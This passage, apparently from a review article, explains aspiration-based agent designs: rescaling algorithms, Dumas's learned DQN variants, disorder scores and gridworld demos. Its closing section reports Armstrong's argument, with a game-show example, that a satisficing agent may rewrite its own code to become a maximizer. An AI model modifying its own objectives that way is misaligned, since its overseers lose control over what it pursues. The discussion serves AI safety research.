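Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, also don't fix the mean return in advance. Their agent maximizes the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It guesses a mean and penalizes the return's squared distance from that guess, which lets dynamic programming solve the task, again with the return so far as part of the state. Then it updates the guess and repeats. They prove that this reaches a local optimum. In their experiments it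 always found the global optimum for investment portfolios and queues, but only local optima for inventory management. An aspiration-based agent doesn't need to search for the mean because the user sets it.

### A choice that stays partly random

The SatisfIA group advises against strictly minimizing any of these scores. Near the end of an episode, few actions may have an interval that contains the target, so an agent that must choose one of them cannot also choose based on safety criteria. Many members of the group also believe that randomness itself makes an agent safer. Dima and colleagues argue that a randomly chosen action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible only if harmful actions are rare among those that meet the target.

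The group therefore proposes a softmin rule. The agent draws its lower and its upper action independently, each with a probability proportional to

exp(−β · L(s, a)),

where L is the score and only actions on the correct side of the target take part. At β = 0 all eligible actions are equally likely, and a large β makes the agent pick the lowest score almost every time. To choose β, one can fix the odds between the best and the worst action. Setting β = η / (L_max − L_min) makes the best action e^η times as likely as the worst.

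Suppose these odds are ten to one and the robot uses the one-step score for its target of 2.5. It picks staying as its lower action with probability 1/11 and walking as its upper action with probability 0.48. Unless it picks both, its pair includes the bus, which it then takes for certain. It therefore takes the bus 96% of the time, compared with 75% if it ignores the scores. The softmin rule keeps some variety in the robot's choices but can't correct a misleading score.

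The SatisfIA project's code library, *webppl-agents-satisfia*, includes an agent that aims for a target expected return. The agent combines several scores, including the variance of the total return and random noise, using adjustable weights. The user can set the target as a single number or an interval.

### From a number to an interval

An aspiration interval [e_low, e_high] is a range into which the expected return must fall. Like a single target, it limits only the average.

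The group uses target intervals because only a thin set of policies hits a single value exactly. A memoryless shopping policy has three parameters: the probabilities of walking, of taking the bus, and of buying two packs at the market. Requiring an average of exactly 2.5 apples usually fixes the third parameter once the other two are chosen, so the policies that meet the target form a surface with no volume, and a policy picked at random has zero probability of lying on it. But if the three probabilities are drawn uniformly, about 35% of policies average between 2 and 3 apples.

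The group considers a policy special, and therefore potentially dangerous, if it has to be this precise. This argument is weak on its own, because the harmless stay/walk mix also lies on the thin surface. A better reason to use a target interval is that it leaves more room for other criteria. Replacing the target with a penalty for missing it would leave even more room, but the user would lose the guarantee.

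### Midpoints and endpoints

The interval algorithm follows the same loop as the basic one:

1. For each action, the agent shifts the state's interval by the shortest distance that brings it inside the action's feasibility interval. If there isn't enough room, it uses the action's whole feasibility interval.
2. It picks a lower action, whose interval has its midpoint at or below the midpoint of the state's interval, and an upper action with its midpoint at or above it.
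3. It takes the upper action with the probability p that makes the midpoints average out.
4. In the next state, it rescales both endpoints separately, just as the basic algorithm rescales a single aspiration.

With m for the midpoint of an interval, the probability in step 3 is

p = (m(s) − m(s, a⁻)) / (m(s, a⁺) − m(s, a⁻)).

For an aspiration of [2, 3], walking gets the interval [3, 4], the bus [2, 3] and staying [0, 0]. If the robot picks staying and walking, the midpoints are 0 and 3.5, so it walks with probability p = 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The mixture of the two intervals is

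2/7 · [0, 0] + 5/7 · [3, 4] ≈ [2.14, 2.86],

which lies inside [2, 3].

If the robot takes the bus, the endpoints 2 and 3 are at relative positions 0 and 1/2 in the bus's feasibility interval [2, 4]. The same positions at the market give [3, 4.5], and at the end of the day the only feasible interval is [0, 0]. The average is ⅔ · [3, 4.5] = [2, 3], as required.

No action's interval may be wider than the state's, because otherwise the mixture could match the state's midpoint and still extend beyond its interval. If walking kept its whole feasibility interval [3, 6], its midpoint would be 4.5 and p would be 5/9. The mixture with staying would then be about [1.67, 3.33], which extends past both ends of the state's interval. With the width limit, the mixture is centered on the state's midpoint and no wider than the state's interval, so it always fits.

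If the model is correct and the initial interval lies entirely within the start state's feasibility interval, the theorem for intervals guarantees that the expected return falls within the initial interval. The proof works backwards as it does for a single value, with intervals in place of numbers.

### What the leeway changes

This algorithm achieves more than the theorem states, because its expected return is always the midpoint of the target interval. Steps 3 and 4 both preserve the midpoint on average. This holds for step 4 because the midpoint of a rescaled interval is the rescaled midpoint. The midpoints therefore behave like ordinary aspirations, and a robot with an aspiration of [2, 3] gets exactly 2.5 apples on average.

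The leeway instead changes what happens after an action that misses the target. With the single target 2.5, a robot that draws walking from the stay/walk pair has to buy one pack. If the target is the interval [2, 3], it reaches the market with the interval [3, 4], whose midpoint is 3.5, and buys two packs with probability 1/6. This avoids committing the robot to minimizing, but it now brings home six apples with probability 5/42, and the variance of its return rises from 1.25 to 3.39. Nothing changes for the bus, since its interval already contains the target.

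### Shifting and shrinking

The version by Dima and colleagues mixes a free choice with a counteracting action and can use the leeway in the average itself. The agent shifts the state's interval into each action's feasibility interval, shrinking it if necessary. It then gives the free choice the highest probability that keeps the mixture inside the state's interval.

Suppose the aspiration is [2, 3], the free choice is walking and the counteracting action is staying. The interval for walking is [3, 4], and the robot walks with probability 3/4, since 3/4 · [3, 4] = [2.25, 3]. This is slightly more than the 5/7 from matching midpoints. If the robot then freely chooses to buy one pack, it doesn't need to counteract that choice, because 3 lies inside [3, 4]. On average it gets 2.25 apples, which is within the aspiration but below its midpoint.

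The agent can give its free choice even more weight by shrinking the intervals further than necessary. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that caps the width of an action's interval at 1 − 1/T times the state's width, where T is the number of steps left. At home, two steps are left, so the cap is half the state's width. Walking therefore gets the interval [3, 3.5], and the robot walks with probability 6/7. If the robot shrank the interval to the single point 3, it could walk every time, but it would then have to buy one pack every time. More freedom now leaves less for later steps, so the schedule spreads it over the episode.

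The agent also shifts and shrinks its target interval when it reaches the next state. It rescales only the midpoint, then places an interval of the old width around it and shrinks that interval if it doesn't fit. If the robot takes the bus with [2, 3] and reaches the market, the rescaled midpoint is 3.75 and the new interval is [3.25, 4.25]. If the day ends instead, the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The average over both outcomes is about [2.17, 2.83], so the robot loses a third of its leeway. Rescaling the endpoints would have kept all of it. Dima and colleagues accept this loss because their method also has to handle several quantities. With several quantities, mapping a whole target set into the next states can produce an average that is larger than the original set.

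Their supplement describes clipping as an alternative to shrinking. If the agent places the interval [5.25, 6.25] around a midpoint of 5.75 at the market, shrinking leaves [5.5, 6], whereas clipping leaves [5.25, 6]. Clipping keeps the intervals larger, with no real drawback when there is only one quantity. With several quantities, each clipping step can make the target set's shape more complicated, and Dima and colleagues expect clipping to take more computation.

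### A satisficer that stops being one

If the upper end of the interval equals the highest feasible return, the aspiration sets only a minimum. A household that wants at least 2.5 apples would set [2.5, 6], and a user who wants a task to succeed with at least 90% probability would set [0.9, 1]. The agent then starts out as a satisficer, and its goal permits maximizing.

With the midpoint algorithm, the robot averages exactly 4.25 apples, the midpoint of [2.5, 6], whichever actions it picks, so it still doesn't maximize.

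Shifting and shrinking can change the goal along the way. If the robot takes the bus, its interval shrinks to [2, 4]. The midpoint, 3, is halfway up the bus's feasibility interval, and the halfway point at the market is 4.5 apples. An interval of width 2 around 4.5 is [3.5, 5.5], so the robot can no longer buy two packs every time. The upper end has dropped below the maximum because the market's feasibility interval, [3, 6], is wider than the bus's. Dima and colleagues conclude that such an agent avoids maximization in more situations than a satisficer.

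A target interval doesn't always prevent maximization. If the robot freely chooses to walk and its interval isn't shrunk further, it reaches the market with the interval [3, 6]. It can then buy two packs every time and bring home six apples, the maximum possible. With the shrinking schedule, it would reach the market with [3.375, 5.125] and could average at most 5.125 apples.

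## Learned versions and their measured results

The agent described so far computes its bounds from a world model. An agent without a model has to estimate the bounds by trying actions and recording what happens. Dumas built three such agents in 2023 and concluded that his implementation wasn't stable enough to replace a maximizing agent.

### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

All three agents modify Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning to maximize. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives the amount δ and reaches state s′, it computes an update target,

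y = δ + γ · (largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b),

and moves its estimate a small step towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a)).

Here γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The update target y is the agent's latest evidence of an action's value and is unrelated to the user's target for the return. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it explores by picking one at random. If it keeps trying every action and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the values of the maximizing policy.

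For problems with too many states to list, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs one estimate per action. To stabilize training, the agent stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, and it computes y with an older, periodically updated copy of the network.

### A fixed relative aspiration

The first of Dumas's algorithms, LRA-DQN, doesn't take a target return. The user sets a local relative aspiration λ, a number from 0 to 1, and in every state the agent aims for the same relative position between its lowest and highest estimates:

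E(s) = (1 − λ) · min Q(s, a) + λ · max Q(s, a)

It picks its actions by the nearest-value rule, so it hits this value on average. The learning rule changes in one place, where the same weighted average replaces the maximum:

y = δ + γ · [(1 − λ) · min Q(s′, b) + λ · max Q(s′, b)]

With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent learns to minimize.

Dumas reports that another intern proved that the table version converges for every λ. He doesn't print the proof, but its main step is short. Suppose two tables differ by at most d in any entry. Then their smallest entries in a given state differ by at most d, and so do their largest, so the update targets differ by at most γ · d. With γ below 1, updating shrinks the difference between the tables on average, just as in ordinary Q-learning. Like an ordinary DQN, the neural-network version has no such guarantee.

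The trouble is that λ doesn't determine the return. In Dumas's example, the agent can move on from the start state to a second state, where it can get 20 or nothing. An agent with relative aspiration λ gets 20λ on average in the second state. It moves on with probability λ, and otherwise gets nothing, so its expected return is

λ · 20λ = 20λ².

Setting λ to 0.5 gives an expected return of 5, a quarter of the maximum, and a target of 10 requires λ ≈ 0.71. The shopping trip has a different curve, 3λ + 3λ², which is the same as for the agent that randomizes with a fixed probability in every state.

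The relationship is linear if actions affect the amount received but not the next state. Each round then adds a weighted average of its worst and best expected amounts, with the same weights every round, so the total is linear in λ. In most environments, however, actions also affect the next state.

A planner could find the right λ by bisection, but a learner would need a training run for each trial value and more runs whenever the user changed the target. Dumas therefore looked for an algorithm that takes the target return as input instead of λ.

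### Three value functions learned together

The second algorithm, AR-DQN, combines a DQN with aspiration rescaling. To rescale, the agent needs the bounds of the action it took. It can't compute them from Q, because it doesn't know which other states it might have reached, so it learns two more value functions alongside Q. The three update targets are

y_low = δ + γ · min Q(s′, b)

y_high = δ + γ · max Q(s′, b)

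y = δ + γ · [(1 − λ′) · min Q(s′, b) + λ′ · max Q(s′, b)]

After an action, the agent finds where Q(s, a) lies between its two learned bounds and aims for the same relative position between the lowest and highest Q in the next state. Unlike the planning algorithm's feasibility interval, these bounds come from the agent's own Q, so they describe what it would get if it took its lowest-valued or highest-valued action once and then resumed its usual behavior.

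The λ′ in the last formula is a smoothed relative position,

λ′ = (1 − μ) · (new position) + μ · (previous position),

with a smoothing parameter μ between 0 and 1. If the position jumps from 0.9 to 0.1, an agent with μ = 0.5 learns as if it were 0.5. Dumas added this to stop the agent from swinging between near-maximizing and near-minimizing behavior.

Without smoothing, the update target y is exactly a weighted average of the other two targets, y_low and y_high, with weights set by the current position of Q between its bounds. If the agent uses a table and a single learning rate, an update therefore moves all three estimates but leaves Q's relative position unchanged. The agent learns the bounds from experience without learning where Q belongs between them.

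Suppose the robot has learned that walking to the market is worth between 3 and 6 apples, and its initial estimate of Q(home, walk) happens to be 5. After walking, it aims for 5 apples and gets 5 on average, so the estimate stays at 5. This does no harm if the target is 2.5 apples. But if the household wants 5.5, every estimate is below the target, so the robot chooses walking, the action with the highest estimate. It then aims for 5 and never learns that it could have gotten 5.5.

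Dumas saw pessimism of this kind in one of his test environments, where estimates that were too low made the agent treat feasible targets as out of reach. His remedy was to carry the gap over to the next state. Without discounting, the corrected aspiration is

E(s) − Q(s, a) + (rescaled aspiration).

In the example this gives 5.5 − 5 + 5 = 5.5, which is right. Averaged over the agent's choice of action the correction is zero, so it preserves consistency. But the corrected aspiration may be infeasible, which plain rescaling rules out. Suppose the target is 2.5 and Q(home, bus) is 3. The robot takes the bus with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home. Plain rescaling has it aim for 4.5 apples at the market, which gives 2.5 on average. The correction lowers this to 4 and is supposed to make up for it after the robot stays at home, but by then the day is over. The average falls to

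5/6 · ⅔ · 4 ≈ 2.22 apples.

To compare corrected rescaling with the hard update, which subtracts the amount just received, Dumas mixed the two with a parameter ρ:

E(s′) = (1 − ρ) · [E(s) − δ] + ρ · [E(s) − Q(s, a) + (rescaled aspiration)]

At ρ = 0 this is the hard update, and at ρ = 1 it is corrected rescaling.

### Two bounds trained separately

Towards the end of the internship, Dumas tried a third algorithm, LRAR-DQN, but didn't have time to explore it thoroughly. It uses the first algorithm to build the bounds for the second. The user picks two relative aspirations, λ⁻ < λ⁺, and trains one LRA-DQN agent for each. Their value functions, Q⁻ and Q⁺, are the lower and upper bounds. The LRAR-DQN agent gets the value of an action by clipping its current aspiration to the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a), so it doesn't learn a third function. It then chooses actions whose values average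 to the aspiration, and rescales the aspiration between the two bounds in the next state.

This is already close to the basic planning algorithm of 2024, with learned bounds in place of computed ones. With λ⁻ = 0.2 and λ⁺ = 0.8, the correct bounds for the shopping trip would be:

| State or action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Home: walk | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Home: take the bus | 2.4 | 3.6 |
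| Home: stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home | 0.72 | 4.32 |

The household can now ask only for targets between 0.72 and 4.32 apples. In return, a clipped action no longer commits the robot to an extreme. If the target is 4 and the robot takes the bus, it aims for 5.4 apples at the market and buys two packs with probability 0.8 instead of every time.

The design also avoids the circular dependency in AR-DQN. Neither bound depends on the other or on the user's target, so the agent can learn them separately and then pursue any target between them without retraining. AR-DQN needs a new training run for each target because the target influences which actions the agent tries and what it learns from them.

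| Algorithm | What the user sets | What the agent learns | What a new target requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRA-DQN | Relative aspiration λ | One value function | A search for the right λ |
| AR-DQN | Target return | Three value functions that depend on one another | A new training run |
| LRAR-DQN | Target return, λ⁻ and λ⁺ | Two independent value functions | No further training |

### Three test environments

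Dumas tested the neural-network versions in three environments, using Stable Baselines3, an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms, with its default network. He scaled the rewards so that the best possible policy has an expected return of 1.

The simplest environment is an iterated multi-armed bandit. In each round the agent picks one of several arms, and each arm gives a fixed reward plus random noise. The agent observes only how many rounds it has played, and its choices don't affect what it can do later.

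The second is a boat race on a grid, taken from a collection of examples where agents exploit their reward function. The agent gets 3 points for moving onto an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point for any other move. Driving around the course is one of the best strategies.

The third is an empty room from MiniGrid, a set of small grid environments. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it has to reach a goal in the bottom right corner. If it succeeds, its reward before scaling is

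1 − 0.9 · (steps taken / maximum number of steps),

and if it runs out of time it gets nothing. An agent with a target of 0.5 could either arrive after about 56% of the available time or arrive quickly in some episodes and never in others. This environment is the hardest to learn, because the agent receives no reward until the very end.

Unless he notes otherwise, Dumas's graphs show averages over 10 training runs, with 100 evaluation episodes per run to estimate the expected return. For AR-DQN he tested each combination of ρ and μ on 10 different targets, training the agent separately for each, and summarized the misses in a root-mean-square error:

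Err = √( Σᵢ (expected return for target i − target i)² / n ),

where n is the number of targets. A perfect agent has an error of 0. If the ten targets were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, an agent that always maximized would have an error of 0.59, and one that always got half the maximum would have an error of 0.32. Low error can therefore reflect a safe guess as well as control, unless it is well below 0.32. Like the goal itself, the measure looks only at average returns.

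### What the agents achieved

LRA-DQN behaved much as the theory predicts. In the bandit, the return rose linearly with λ. In the boat race, the curve looked quadratic, as in the 20λ² example, so the middle setting gives well under half the maximum. In the empty room, the curve also seemed quadratic, but it was very noisy and dropped at λ = 1. At that setting LRA-DQN is an ordinary maximizing DQN, which Dumas found unstable in this room and had no time to tune. The poor results in the empty room are therefore weak evidence against aspirations.

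For AR-DQN, small values of ρ were crucial. The agent came closest to its targets when it relied mostly on the hard update. More rescaling made it less stable, even though rescaling gives the planning version its guarantee. Smoothing had no clear effect, since μ helped in some combinations but not in others.

LRAR-DQN did better in two of the three environments. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, the two agents that supply the bounds had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. Rescaling did worse than the hard update at that point but had caught up after a million steps. The hard update did not improve with the extra training, which fits Dumas's explanation that rescaling needs precise values and the hard update mostly doesn't.

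In the empty room, LRAR-DQN performed poorly. Dumas suspects that the two bound agents saw different parts of the room. The lower one mostly learned to linger in the top left corner, while the upper one learned to head for the exit. An agent with a moderate target may then spend its time in states that were rare in at least one network's training, so it rescales between a good estimate and a poor one. Dumas proposes training both networks further on the states that the LRAR-DQN agent visits, but he didn't test this.

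In theory, the hard update fails when chance takes the agent to a state from which it can't reach the remaining target. As Dumas describes them, none of the three environments has random movement, and the only chance element is noise in the bandit's rewards. The hard update therefore has little opportunity to fail, and a tie was about the best result that rescaling could achieve. Dumas's report doesn't include a test with something like the unreliable bus, which would show whether a learned agent can benefit from rescaling.

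### Why a target is harder to learn than a maximum

A maximizer needs only the correct ranking of its actions, which it usually learns long before its value estimates are accurate. Suppose two actions are always worth 1 and 2 apples, all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After one update each, the estimates are 0.1 and 0.2. The order is already correct, but each estimate needs 22 updates to get within 10% of its true value. Estimates for early states take even longer, because they depend on estimates for later states, which also start too low.

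An aspiration-based agent with such estimates doesn't just miss at random. It tends to overshoot. Suppose the robot already knows the correct values at the market, but all its bounds at home are still half of what they should be. It therefore believes that walking yields between 1.5 and 3 apples and the bus between 1 and 2. For a target of 2.5 it walks, because only that interval contains the target. The target is two thirds of the way up the interval, so the robot aims for the same position at the market:

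3 + ⅔ · 3 = 5 apples.

The robot brings home twice as much as the household wanted. If it takes the bus instead, the target is above the whole interval, so the robot lowers the target to the top of the interval and then buys two packs whenever it reaches the market. When amounts are positive, underestimating them makes ordinary targets look too high, so the agent maximizes.

The hard update tolerates inaccurate estimates better because it subtracts amounts that the agent has received. Take the agent that can buy one apple or none on each of 100 days and wants 50. Suppose its estimates are all close to zero but correctly rank buying above not buying. With the hard update, its aspiration starts far above both estimates, so it buys. After 50 purchases the aspiration has fallen to zero, so the agent buys nothing for the rest of the episode and ends with exactly 50 apples, even though its estimates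 were very inaccurate.

With Dumas's corrected rescaling, the same agent subtracts its estimate of the return instead of the amount it received. The estimate is close to zero, so the aspiration stays near 50 and the agent buys an apple every day. This matches what Dumas observed in the bandit, where the correction made the agent maximize early in training.

More experience would correct these errors if the agent learned from data collected by a fixed policy, but in AR-DQN the policy and the estimates change together. The bounds come from Q, the relative position comes from Q and the bounds, and the update target for Q comes from that position. The agent also uses Q to choose its actions, so wrong estimates affect which data it collects. This leads it to follow poor strategies early in training, and as the exploration rate falls towards zero, it can get stuck with one of them and keep missing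 its target on average.

An ordinary DQN has a milder version of this problem, since its estimates also influence its behavior. But its update target is always based on the best action the agent knows of, while AR-DQN's target for Q depends on an aspiration that shifts with the estimates. LRAR-DQN removes most of this interdependence and was the version in which rescaling caught up. It still needs accurate estimates, which is consistent with the tenfold longer training.

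### Learning after 2023

In the call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, Heitzig planned to develop mostly reinforcement learning algorithms. By the time SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* appeared in April 2024, the group had postponed learning and switched to planning, which it said worked much better. The comparison is not quite even because the planning agents received a correct world model and the learning agents did not.

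The introduction also lists the working hypothesis that the core decision rule must be hard-coded rather than learned. This rules out a single network that turns a requested return directly into actions. LRAR-DQN is a learning agent but fits the hypothesis fairly well, because training supplies only the bounds and a fixed rule uses them to choose actions.

In their 2024 paper, Dima and colleagues are more optimistic about learning. They point out that an agent can also learn the values of its reference policies, for example with deep expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning in which the update target averages over the actions the policy might take next. They write that preliminary experiments suggest this is "a viable approach" for a single quantity. They give no figures and don't describe the experiments, so the remark is weaker evidence than Dumas's results.

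It doesn't contradict them either. With one quantity, the reference policies are the ones that maximize and minimize it, so learning their values amounts to two ordinary reinforcement learning tasks that don't depend on the target. This is the LRAR design with λ⁻ = 0 and λ⁺ = 1, and Dumas's results improved when he moved toward it.

Dima and colleagues also compare how much training their method needs with an earlier method by Miryoosefi and colleagues, which learns a policy whose expected returns lie in a chosen convex set. The earlier method appears to need up to about 1/ε² learning passes for an error below ε, or on the order of 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Dima and colleagues' method needs two passes to learn its two reference policies. The comparison doesn't account for how long each pass must run before its values are accurate enough to rescale with, which was the bottleneck in 2023.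 An agent that also minimizes variance needs a further pass, because it must also learn the consequences of its own policy.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Dumas's experiments or new results for his algorithms. His project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning*, links to his public code. SatisfIA still lists reinforcement learning among its methods and names several members who work on it, but its project page includes no results from learned agents.

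Decision Transformer, a network that takes a desired return as input, also has difficulty hitting the requested return. It learns from recorded episodes and uses the hard update. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) starts from the finding that the original model's actual return fails to match the requested one. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) tested several variants with different requests and still found a significant gap. It adds a learned value function to the training so that higher requests lead to actions with higher estimated values. This teaches the network the correct order of requests but does not ensure that the actual return matches the request exactly.

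The 2024 transformer paper also has a slightly different goal, which is to minimize the average absolute difference between the requested return and each episode's return. If the request is 2.5 apples, the robot does best on this measure by always bringing home 3, which misses the aspiration by half an apple. The same is true of a squared penalty.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes another way to keep single episodes on target. The agent's state includes a stock, a running total of reward that starts at minus the desired return. For a return of at least 5, the stock starts at −5, and an agent that receives a reward of 3 ends at −2, a shortfall of 2. The agent minimizes the expected shortfall. With two stocks, it can keep the return inside an interval. If some policy stays inside the interval in every episode, the best policy does too.

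Without discounting, the stock is the aspiration under the hard update with the opposite sign. Subtraction is the right rule here, as it is for a budget that applies to each episode. However, the agent has to learn a value for every combination of state and stock, and it again maximizes an objective, the negative of the expected violation.

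## Gridworld demonstrations and the question of extreme behaviour

With a known world model, the SatisfIA group could study how its agents behave without the difficulties of learning. The group planned to run them in gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves between the squares of a board. In his call for collaborators, *AISC project: SatisfIA*, Heitzig wanted the team to form hypotheses about the safety of this behavior and then prove them, refute them or support them with numerical evidence. The group has since published code, a video of one episode and several proofs, but apparently no measurements of how safely the agents behave.

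### Two code libraries and one video

One of the two libraries uses WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. It extends *webppl-agents*, a package with planning agents, gridworlds, bandits and a function for drawing the grids. The SatisfIA project added a type of agent called makeMDPAgentSatisfia. Users set its target with the parameter aleph0 and can run it on a small grid, GW3, with a ready-made command.

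The main library is in Python. *Code for ADT2024 paper* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2024) archives the version that accompanies the paper by Dima and colleagues, with agents that pursue targets for several quantities at once. The archive is a single 81-kilobyte file, and its public record lists no benchmark results.

The video from the same paper shows an agent that starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and has ten steps. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Every cell carries two random numbers, which the agent receives when it lands there, so its return is a point in the plane. The target is a square region of that plane, which the agent shifts and shrinks as it moves. The region's area falls by a tenth of its original size per step and reaches zero at the end. In this episode, the agent's final return lies inside the original square.

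The guarantee covers only the average over many episodes, so this outcome was not certain. Dima and colleagues present the video as an illustration, and one run can't show how often such an agent lands inside its target. The video also provides no evidence about safety, because nothing on the grid can go wrong.

The paper's only measurements concern computation. They show how many policies the agent had to try before it found a suitable set of reference policies, in 1,000 random environments for each number of quantities d from 1 to 8. Each environment had ten steps and about a million possible endings. The average number of attempts was always below 2d + 1, or below 17 for eight quantities.

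SatisfIA's project page says that aspirations reduce the likelihood of extreme actions. It lists the AI safety gridworlds, small environments that each test for one safety problem, as an example of where the team runs its agents. The third post in the group's sequence announced a follow-up about test environments, but none of the five posts listed in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* is about them. No benchmark numbers appear to exist for either library, so the claim seems to rest on arguments and small examples. A fair test would give a maximizer and several aspiration-based agents the same world model and count, for example, how many vases each one breaks. One of the aspiration-based agents should choose at random among the actions that meet its target, to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the safety criteria.

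### Scores for disorder and unusual actions

The argument for these agents is that aiming for a target return leaves them some freedom in how they act, which they can use to meet safety criteria as well. Dima and colleagues propose several such criteria and combine them in a weighted sum, which the agent uses as the loss in its softmin rule.

The most original one is the disordering potential. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the rest of the episode if it tried to, or if it broke down. The measure is Shannon entropy, which is highest when many courses of events are equally likely. The agent computes it backwards from the end of the episode:

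H(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log Σₐ exp(H(s, a))

with H = 0 in terminal states. On the shopping trip the results are easy to read, because exp(H) is the number of equally likely courses that a maximally disorderly robot could produce:

| State or action | H | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.69 | 2 |
| Home: stay | 0 | 1 |
| Home: walk | 0.69 | 2 |
| Home: take the bus | 1.10 | 3 |
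| Home | 1.79 | 6 |

The bus has the highest score because it combines the risk of being late with the choice at the market. For a target of 2.5 apples, a robot that prefers low scores picks staying as its lower action and walking as its upper one. This mix had the smallest variance in the earlier comparison, although the score was not designed to select for low variance.

A second criterion compares the agent's behavior with a default policy, for example one learned from watching people do similar tasks. An action gets a higher penalty the less often the default policy takes it. If people almost never stay at home when they need apples, staying gets a high penalty, so this criterion can disagree with the first. The group has also proposed measuring how much the agent changes its environment by the expected distance between the first and last states of the episode.

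The way such scores are combined also affects safety. In a plain sum, a very good score on one criterion can make up for a terrible score on another. The agent could instead use only each action's worst score, which rules out such trade-offs. Or it could keep only the actions whose first score lies in the best tenth of the range, filter those by the second criterion, and so on. The group warns that any combination may leave out something important, and that an agent that strictly minimizes it would again be optimizing a misspecified objective.

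### Fourteen apples in a week

A criterion that sounds moderate can still backfire. In an example from the SatisfIA group, an agent has to come home with 14 apples after a week. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, so its total can end anywhere from −42 to 42. The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two apples a day.

The first rule the group tried was to keep the agent's aspiration away from the ends of the feasibility interval. If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, six days remain, so the interval is [*a* − 36, *a* + 36], with its middle at *a*. The target of 14 lies in the interval of every action, so the agent can still meet it whichever action it takes. The rule favors the action whose interval has its middle closest to 14, which is to harvest six apples, the maximum. On the second day the agent needs eight more, so it harvests six again. It harvests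 the last two on the third day and does nothing for the rest of the week.

The second rule instead favors days on which the agent harvests or eats as little as possible. The agent now follows the first schedule in reverse, doing nothing for as long as it can while still reaching its target. After four idle days, it has three days left. If it idled again, it could harvest at most 12 apples, so it harvests two on the fifth day and the maximum of six on each of the last two.

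The group also tried adding the two squared distances, measured in apples. The agent still harvests six on the first day, because (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100 is less than (14 − 5)² + 5² = 106. But the result depends on the units. If the agent first divides each distance by that distance's largest possible value for the day, it never harvests six.

| Rule | Harvest on days 1 to 7 | Sum of squared harvests |
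|---|---|---|
| Aspiration near the middle of its interval | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Smallest harvest or meal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Sum of both, in apples | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple | 58 |
| Sum of both, each relative to its largest value | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order | 48 |
| Smallest sum of squares over the whole week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

The group attributes the failure to the rules looking only one step ahead. The last row supports this explanation. With n days left and e apples to go, the smallest possible sum of squares is e²/n, which the agent reaches by harvesting e/n apples each day. An agent that takes the later days into account finds the moderate plan at once.

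However, someone first had to decide that the agent should avoid large daily harvests. A farsighted agent with the wrong criterion would consistently make the wrong choices. The example also assumes that the agent strictly minimizes its score, which the group advises against. Under a softmin rule, the same preferences would make the lopsided schedules more likely, not certain.

### Moderate reference policies

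One can also prevent extremes by computing the bounds from more moderate reference policies. For the target of 14 apples, these could be "harvest one a day" and "harvest three a day", which give 7 and 21 apples.

This changes the results of both one-step rules. On the first day, the interval for harvesting a apples is now [a + 6, a + 18], with midpoint a + 12, so the first rule picks two apples that day and every later day. The second rule still leads to procrastination, but a milder kind, with daily harvests of 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. After two idle days, a third would leave the agent unable to reach its target at three apples a day, so it starts work earlier than before and never harvests more than three in a day.

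The moderate bounds do not forbid extreme actions. Harvesting six apples on the first day has the interval [12, 24], which contains 14, so an agent that chose at random could still do it. The bounds ensure that the agent can then reach its target by moderate means. To rule out harvesting six apples in a day, the user would have to remove that action or give it a bad score.

The user also needs a source of reference policies. A policy learned from people is an obvious candidate for everyday tasks, but it may not exist for a task that nobody has done before. For several quantities, Dima and colleagues use a search that looks for policies whose returns lie in suitable directions from the target, regardless of how extreme their actions are. The method therefore supports moderation, but the user has to supply it.

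The choice of target matters at least as much. If a household asks for 42 apples, the agent must harvest the maximum of six every day, just as a maximizer would. The same happens on a smaller scale when an agent falls behind. If it still needs 12 apples with two days left, it must harvest six on both days. Clipping is the formal version of this problem, and it can commit the agent to maximizing or minimizing after a single action. A target interval gives the agent some leeway, but an interval from 40 to 42 would still require it to harvest close to the maximum.

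### Sally at the game show

A different objection is that an agent that doesn't maximize may turn itself into one that does. Stuart Armstrong made this argument about satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a satisficer aims for at least 9 expected paperclips and can rewrite its own code. A maximizer would make at least as many paperclips in expectation as a satisficer, so becoming a maximizer is one way to meet the goal. It may also be the easiest way if the alternative is a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to prevent this.

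A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer must become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally the satisficer, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expected number is ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would decline the 9 and get 10, for an expected 9 overall, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer.

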